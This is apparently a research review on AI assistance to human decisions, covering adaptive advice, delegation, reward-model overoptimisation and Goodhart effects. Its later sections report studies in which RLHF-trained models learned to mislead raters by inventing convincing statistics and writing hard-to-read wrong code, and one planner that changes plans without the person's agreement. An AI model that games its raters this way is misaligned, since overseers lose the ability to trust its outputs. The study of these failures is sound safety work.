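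The adviser chooses each suggestion by running a *tree search*. Each simulation draws one possible combination of goal and bias from the adviser's current beliefs, tries a suggestion, predicts the person's response and continues for a few steps. The adviser averages the results over many simulations (750,000 in one experiment) and makes the suggestion with the best average. A suggestion that would reveal something about the person can have the best average because it improves later advice.

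### Planning day trips and managing stock

In De Peuter and Kaski's first experiment, simulated people planned a day trip of up to 12 hours, choosing from 100 attractions. About half refused to add any attraction more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with automated planners that first asked the person to choose between pairs of trips or first watched them plan. They counted each comparison the person answered and each action the person took as one interaction.

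From 18 interactions onwards, advice led to significantly better trips than any of the automated planners, and a hybrid that could also change the trip itself did so from 8. Advisers that assumed nobody had the 500-metre habit, or that everybody did, were significantly worse than the full version after 11 interactions.

The hybrid could add a distant attraction without the person's agreement. The new route then passed within 500 metres of other attractions, so the person became willing to consider them. In a version of the experiment where nobody ignored distant attractions, the hybrid had no significant advantage over advice alone. Much of its benefit therefore came from getting around the person's flawed score, but people using it could no longer stop every bad change.

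In the second experiment, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make in each of 50 periods. They planned for a single level of demand, which optimists set too high and pessimists too low. For each method, the last column shows how much of the gap it closed between an unaided manager and an automated one with the true reward.

| Method | Total reward | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
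| Unaided manager | 123.7 | 0% |
| Automation after watching 10 decisions | 165.6 | 66% |
| Hybrid of advice and automation | 175.0 | 80% |
| Advice, assuming every manager is a pessimist | 173.3 | 78% |
| Advice, assuming no bias | 175.5 | 81% |
| Advice, assuming every manager is an optimist | 179.9 | 88% |
| Advice, with the bias inferred | 185.5 | 97% |
| Automation with the true reward | 187.6 | 100% |

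Advice closed nearly the whole gap, so the managers' wrong demand estimates can't have blocked much useful advice. With advice, though, the manager still had to make all 50 decisions. When managers were to make very few decisions themselves, full automation based only on general assumptions about their goals did best.

De Peuter and Kaski say advice works well largely because a person can ignore bad suggestions, whereas an automated planner's bad changes take effect. But both experiments simulated people using the same two-stage model that the adviser used. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they note that some biases could make people accept bad advice.

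### When the best advice makes things worse

Good advice can also do harm when people follow only part of it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two decisions, which we can picture as a drive. Going left at the start leads to a safe road worth 0.5. Going right leads to a junction, where a right turn is worth 1 and a left turn −1. Without advice, an inexperienced driver always takes the safe road and gets 0.5, but they would turn at random if they reached the junction.

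The best route is right and then right again, so an assistant that suggests the best action says "right" both times. Suppose the driver accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. With probability 1 − α they take the safe road and get 0.5. With probability α they reach the junction, where they accept the second suggestion with probability α and get 1, or turn at random and get 0 on average. The expected result is

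$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha^2$$

The driver would get 0.5 alone and gets 0.74 with α = 0.8. But for any α between 0 and 0.5, they do worse than they would alone. The worst case is α = 0.25, which gives 0.4375. The driver then often follows the advice into a position that they can handle only by following it again.

The danger remains even when the driver accepts most suggestions. If the loss from the wrong turn is 1,000 instead of 1, a driver who accepts 99% of suggestions averages −3.96. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, use a similar model and show that even rare departures from optimal advice can make the result arbitrarily worse than both always following the advice and keeping to the person's usual practice.

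The assistant can fix this by planning for what the person will do after hearing the advice. Dieckow and Murena replace the original problem with one in which a suggestion leads to its intended result with probability α, and otherwise to wherever the person's own choice would lead. Solving this problem gives the best advice for that person. In the original example, reaching the junction is worth α to a driver who will hear "right" there, so the assistant should send the driver there only if α is above 0.5.

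Dieckow and Murena state that a person who receives this advice does at least as well as they would alone, from any starting point. When acceptance is constant, this is because an assistant could always suggest what the person was going to do anyway. That would change nothing, so the best possible suggestions can't leave the person worse off.

The guarantee holds only if the assistant knows how often the person accepts advice and what they do when they reject it. If the driver's α is 0.25 but the assistant believes it is 0.8, the assistant will send them towards the junction and leave them worse off. If α is 0.8 but the assistant believes it is 0.25, it will recommend the safe road, and the driver will miss a possible gain but still get 0.5.

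Dieckow and Murena tested the method with simulated people who walked across a grid to a target, attracted by some landmarks and repelled by others. Across 20 random sets of attractions, advice adapted to a known person earned more on average than recommending the task's best actions, particularly when acceptance was low. Greatly overestimating acceptance did the most damage.

Dieckow and Murena also built an assistant that starts without knowing the person and updates its beliefs after each response. On a map with strongly repellent areas, it matched an assistant with full knowledge whenever α was 0.3 or less. When people became less willing to accept advice over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the places that mattered most. These results come from a toy problem, and Dieckow and Murena say that tests with real people are still needed.

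### What happens with real people

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision.

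The results use *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI system alone, the combination outperformed both, beating the people by 0.46. When the AI system alone did better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54.

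Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI system:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. The figures fit this explanation. People could have reached 69% on the reviews by following the system in a random 78% of cases and using their own judgement in the rest. On the birds, any such random mixture would have scored between 73% and 81%, so the participants, who reached 90%, must have accepted right suggestions more readily than wrong ones.

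Telling people how confident the system was, or explaining its suggestions, made no significant difference on average. The type of task did matter. A person and a system together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when people chose among set options, and better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The experiments also varied widely, and all predate current language models. These data suggest, but can't confirm, that a person's veto will lower the result more often if newer systems outperform people at more tasks.

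People at work also override advice, sometimes with good reason. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode a system's recommendations 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77%. But their overrides increased profitability for products still growing, possibly because the system had little past data on them. At the online retailer Alibaba, researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where packers were likely to reject the original advice. Rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

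Choosing what to say also mattered in *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where participants managed a virtual kitchen. An algorithm produced short tips about the decisions with the largest consequences. In one version of the game, 35% of participants who saw such a tip achieved the best possible result in the final round, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. In a harder version, 19% of those who saw the tip did so, compared with less than 1% in the other groups. Tips that copied the optimal strategy did poorly because they didn't concentrate on the decisions that mattered. Earlier players also suggested tips. In the harder version, they rightly advised having the server cook, but only once, when the best plan had the server cook twice.

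*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tests advice that takes into account the mistakes a person is likely to make later. In chess, the move that a strong engine rates highest may lead to a position that only a strong player can handle. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of each rating move and how often they go on to win. They used it to find the move that gives a player of a given rating the best expected result.

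In simulations where the assistant chose one move per game, a move adapted to the player won over 2 percentage points more often than the engine's choice for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 points more often for players rated 2400. The advantage disappeared when the assistant intervened often enough, because the rest of the game no longer resembled the player's own play. Adapted moves remained better with interventions on up to half of the moves for players rated 800, and on up to 5% for players rated 2400.

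Twenty club players then played 600 games from positions where the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the adapted move than after either the engine's move or a typical human one. The gap to the engine's move was over 35 points among the weakest players, but there was no difference among the strongest. The positions were chosen to show a large effect, so these gaps don't apply to ordinary games. The study shows that the best move for a person depends on what they will do next. Because the researchers made the move before the player took over, we can't tell whether players would have accepted the adapted move.

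Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, use another method that doesn't require the person to accept advice. An AI agent narrows down the available actions, and the person chooses among those that remain. Straitouri and colleagues report that this can produce better decisions than the person or the agent makes alone. In the four-option example with D overrated, removing D would raise the person's average from 5.0 to about 7.7. As with the harmful menus discussed earlier, the assistant first has to know that D is a bad option.

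### When to hand over the choice

A simple calculation, using right and wrong answers, shows when automation beats advice. Let *u* be the share of cases in which only the system is right, and *d* the share in which only the person is right. The person accepts a fraction *c* of the system's suggestions in the first group and a fraction *w* in the second. Automation gains everything the person would have lost by rejecting good advice, and loses everything they would have saved by rejecting bad advice. It is therefore better when

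$$u(1-c) > d(1-w)$$

If the person accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often, this condition reduces to *u* > *d*, so the more accurate party should decide. The hotel reviews are consistent with this case. If the person's and the system's errors are independent, the system is right and the person wrong on about 33 reviews in 100, and the reverse is true on about 15. A person who accepts 78% of suggestions in both groups rejects about 7 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so automation raises accuracy by 4 points.

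With the birds, the corresponding numbers are 14 good suggestions and 22 bad ones. A person who accepted 80% of the good suggestions and 10% of the bad ones would produce the observed 90%. That person would reject about 3 good suggestions and 20 bad ones, so automation would lose 17 points.

Even an accurate system can make worse decisions for a person if its goals differ from theirs. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare an agent's accuracy, its values and its *reach*, the options available to it. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get 0. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can find out one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared Alice's goals, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But Bob's payoff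 from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when she would be better off leaving it closed, and sometimes leaves it closed when she would be better off opening it. Alice would then get only 1.92 on average if Bob decided, less than if she always opened the box, so she should make the decision herself.

Bob could advise Alice instead. When he says "don't open", the box is still worth 0.25 on average, so she should open it anyway and get her usual 2. If she followed him blindly, she would get 1.92. She would do best if Bob told her which value he had ruled out and let her decide. She would then get the full 2.33, more than with advice or delegation, because she can use the information correctly.

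Delegating to someone with access to more options can be worthwhile even if their judgement is no better. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. Both judge the boxes in the same way. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so she would gain by delegating even if he charged her 1.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it makes sense for Alice to hand over *every* decision to Bob only if she would agree with his preferences between any two acts once she learned his beliefs and values. Delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense with far less agreement.

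People often delegate by category, which affects how a developer should design the system. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that act without the person reviewing each choice. In one example, an agent books flights. Suppose the most a traveller should pay is 50 for a personal trip or 250 for a business trip when fares are low, and 150 or 350 when they are high. The traveller knows the type of trip but not the state of the market, so they set limits of 100 for personal trips and 300 for business trips, which are always 50 off. The agent has data on the market but not on the type of trip. Its best limits across all trips are 150 when fares are low and 250 when they are high, which are always 100 off, so the traveller never uses it.

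A developer could instead design the agent for personal trips only, with limits of 50 and 150. It would be exactly right for those trips and 200 off for business trips. The traveller would delegate the personal trips, handle the business trips themselves and be better off overall, even though the agent would be worse on its own. Greenwood and colleagues show that the best delegate can be arbitrarily better for the person than the most accurate standalone system. Finding the best delegate is NP-hard in general, but repeatedly redesigning the agent for the cases in which people use it often works well.

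Both of these models assume that the person compares delegates correctly, at least on average, but someone with a flawed score may not. In the four-option example with D overrated, if one delegate always picks A and another always picks D, the person would choose the one that picks D, because they score D at 10 and A at 6, although D is actually worth 1.

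## Optimising a learned model of human ratings

Someone who can't write a good summary can often tell which of two summaries is better, because judging them only requires reading them and comparing them with the original, not thinking of a good wording. The tacit knowledge that Cunningham describes is an extreme case of this.

A writer's shortfall is often mostly search loss, because any text has an enormous number of possible summaries and the writer considers only the few that come to mind. A system that imitates the writer reproduces the results of that narrow search, while one that learns how the writer rates summaries can generate hundreds and apply the writer's score to each. Scoring loss remains, but removing the search loss can improve the summaries a great deal when people are much better at judging them than at producing them.

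### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Their data included 123,169 posts, each with a summary by the person who posted it. Paid raters compared pairs of summaries about 65,000 times. The researchers used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each summary a number. The difference between two summaries' numbers predicts the rater's choice by the softmax rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

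Raters preferred the summaries of a rating-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the rate was 43%. A rating-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters achieved an even higher rate. Its summaries tended to be longer, but the rate was still about 65% after adjusting for length.

Different people wrote and judged the original summaries. The posters who wrote them may have written a line quickly and for free, while the raters were trained and paid. The result therefore shows that a system trained on ratings can write better summaries than the writers in its data, but not that it can write better ones than the raters. The rating also took thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have people spend as long writing high-quality summaries for a model to imitate,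 so they don't know how well imitation would have done with equally expensive data.

The researchers took their own judgement as the standard for a good summary. In an earlier project, raters had thought highly of model-written summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions and monitored their agreement. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers had brought the raters' scores close to their own standard before any system learned from those scores.

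### Choosing the best of *n*

The simplest way to use a learned score is *best-of-n*: generate *n* options and keep the one with the highest score. To calculate the gain, put true value and score on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

$$V = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$$

where *E* is a normal variable unrelated to *S*. Choosing by *S* favours neither high nor low values of *E*, so *E* averages zero among the chosen options. The expected true value of the choice is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal variables. The table shows the gain, in standard deviations, over an option picked at random. The last column describes an invented scorer who is exactly right about 999 options in 1,000.

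| Options | Perfect score | Score with ρ = 0.6 | Exact score with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 0.00 |

With ρ = 0.6, the system gets 60% of the perfect scorer's gain, however many options it generates. The scoring loss grows from 0.62 with 10 options to 1.54 with 10,000, but the gain keeps growing. Scoring 100 options imperfectly gains almost as much as scoring 10 perfectly. If a person's own drafts are on average one standard deviation better than the system's, the system overtakes the person once it generates about 13 drafts.

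The last scorer does very well with few options but is useless with many. One score in 1,000 has an extra error of hundreds or thousands of points, unrelated to the option's value. If any options have this error, one of them gets the top score, even though it is no better than average. The chance that at least one option has the error is 1% among 10 options, 63% among 1,000 and almost 100% among 10,000.

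In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. They treat a score as true value plus an independent error, and select only options that score above a threshold. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually removes the whole gain, leaving the selected options no better, on average, than the unselected ones. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options instead rises without limit.

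The difference depends on the most likely cause of an extreme score. A normally distributed value is more than 10 standard deviations above average about once in 10²³ options. If an error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², it exceeds 10 once in 100 options, so a score of 10 is almost certainly due to error.

Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, hoping to keep it where the learned score is reliable. If the score's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. A model can very rarely produce an output that the score vastly overrates, and otherwise behave as before. It then earns a high average reward and stays close to its starting point, but is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues show that such a model exists, but not that training would find it.

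They also examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but the researchers couldn't observe them directly. Both theorems also assume that error is independent of value, which the researchers say seems false in practice.

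### Where true reward peaks

In the normal case, more selection always helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens with learned reward models. Tracing the whole curve with human raters would have been very expensive, so they replaced the rater with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, and treated its score as the true value. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

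They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 for 10 options, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score, *R*:

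$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy's size and training data. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means that the gain runs out sooner. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| Method | Distance *d* at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
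|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | α/2β | α²/4β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) |

With α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which takes about 150 options. It returns to zero when *d* = 4, but that would take about 24 million options. A developer who uses best-of-*n* with these values is therefore more likely to lose part of the gain than all of it. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each step starts from where the previous one ended. On its curve, the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

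Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 options, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, probably because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

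Ordinary noise can't explain the decline after the peak. If a score is true value plus independent normal error, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.6, then on average 36% of an option's lead over the average score is true value. An option with a higher score would still have a higher expected value, so the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are far too long.

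Stiennon and colleagues had already found that light optimisation against an early version of their reward model produced summaries that human raters liked more. With heavy optimisation, raters liked the summaries less, and the reward model's predictions eventually ran opposite to their preferences. Even the final version favoured longer summaries too much. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

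### Errors in the copy and errors in the rater

In both studies, the decline came from errors in copying. The raters disliked the over-optimised summaries, and the gold model gave low scores to the over-optimised answers, so a perfect copy of either would not have chosen them. The raters' own errors are a separate problem, which Gao and colleagues say their experiment doesn't capture because the gold model is right by definition.

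One of their examples shows both kinds of error. The prompt was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", the traditional solution, which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. From 100, the proxy made a copying error by picking an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. If the sponge is the better answer, that error is in the gold model, and a perfect proxy would also have ranked the pothole answer higher.

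When true values and scores are jointly normal, we can calculate how much each kind of error reduces the gain. Suppose a rater's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true value, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the rater's. If the reward model's errors in copying the rater are unrelated to true value, its correlation with true value is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Choosing the option it scores highest out of 100 then gains 1.20 standard deviations on average. A perfect copy of the rater would gain 1.50, and a perfect scorer would gain 2.51. More comparisons from the rater could therefore add up to 0.30 to the gain, but they could not recover the other 1.00.

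Even the recoverable part comes slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. These comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and in their model they reveal nothing about any other answer. The system can therefore do no better than pick the best of the answers it has information about. Assuming that values are normally distributed, they prove that

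$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true value, *K* is the limit on KL divergence and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the bound, so extra comparisons don't raise it if the limit on divergence stops the model from moving far enough to use them. Letting the model move further without more comparisons doesn't raise the bound either, and it risks over-optimisation. The limit on divergence should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

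Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). They optimised over up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score rose almost in a straight line with the square root of log *M*, which explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted about as well. The square root of log *M* is only 1.4 times as large at 300,000 comparisons as at 600, and doubling the 300,000 would increase it by less than 3%.

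The pattern held when the researchers added softmax noise that reversed about a third of the labels. With this kind of noise, the better answer was still more likely to win each comparison. A rater's consistent bias is different, because more comparisons train the proxy to reproduce it more exactly. The study used a gold model in place of human raters, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

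Collecting fresh comparisons during training can reduce copying errors more efficiently, because raters then judge the kinds of output that optimisation has produced. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. If the raters overrate some kind of answer, they will overrate it in the fresh comparisons too.

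### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Raters can notice that outputs have become worse when optimisation exploits an error in the learned model, but their approval keeps rising when it exploits their own errors. To tell these cases apart, researchers need tasks where they know the right answers and the raters don't.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that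 problem, of which there were 34 on average.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

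35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. False approvals are the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
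|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become lazier.

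After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, its arguments had sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test a rater wrote, whereas before training its incorrect programs usually failed the first test. Training had found outputs that raters badly overrate, like option D in the four-option example.

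Wen and colleagues tried to detect such outputs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on the new programming model. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to identify flawed programs almost perfectly, but in a model they had deliberately trained to write them.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems or more careful reviewers, because the models had only 7 billion parameters and the raters had only minutes to judge the outputs. The two question-answering results are better evidence about learning from actual ratings than the programming result, which depends on a reward that the researchers designed to resemble raters' behaviour.

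### Verifiable outcomes and assisted raters

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct outputs, and when they were wrong, they misled raters far less often. The training method was the same, so the reward was probably the cause of the problem.

Like other training on outcomes, this works only if the outcome measures the right thing. A computer can also verify that a program passes two easy tests, but rewarding that outcome produced the misleading programs. It is much harder for a bad program to pass the full set of tests, but a program that passes could still fail on a case that none of them covers. Many tasks, such as summarising a post, have no comparable test.

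For those tasks, developers can try to improve the raters' judgement. In the normal model, raising a rater's correlation with true value from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the gain from 100 options from 1.50 to 2.01 standard deviations. With the correlation still at 0.6, the system would need roughly 1,400 options to gain as much.

Some ways of helping raters are simple. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what each summary seemed to say before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities that the raters might otherwise have missed. Taking the most common verdict of three raters on the same pair of summaries raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting removes individual slips but not mistakes that most raters share.

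A language model can also help raters by dividing a task into easier parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer or arguing against another model in a debate. Test cases from a model would have addressed one weakness of the programming raters, who wrote too few and made them too easy. Wen and colleagues did not test assisted raters, but they reviewed this research in 2024 and found that most studies had not checked whether the help worked on subtle, misleading errors.

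An assistant that has learned from the same raters may also share their blind spots. If raters trust any argument that contains statistics, a critic trained to write criticisms they approve of may not question the statistics. An assistant that helps at first may also soon stop helping once developers train a model against the assisted ratings. Unaided raters misjudged 31% of the programs before training and 46% after it, so testing assisted raters on outputs from an untrained model could greatly overstate how reliable those raters will be after training.
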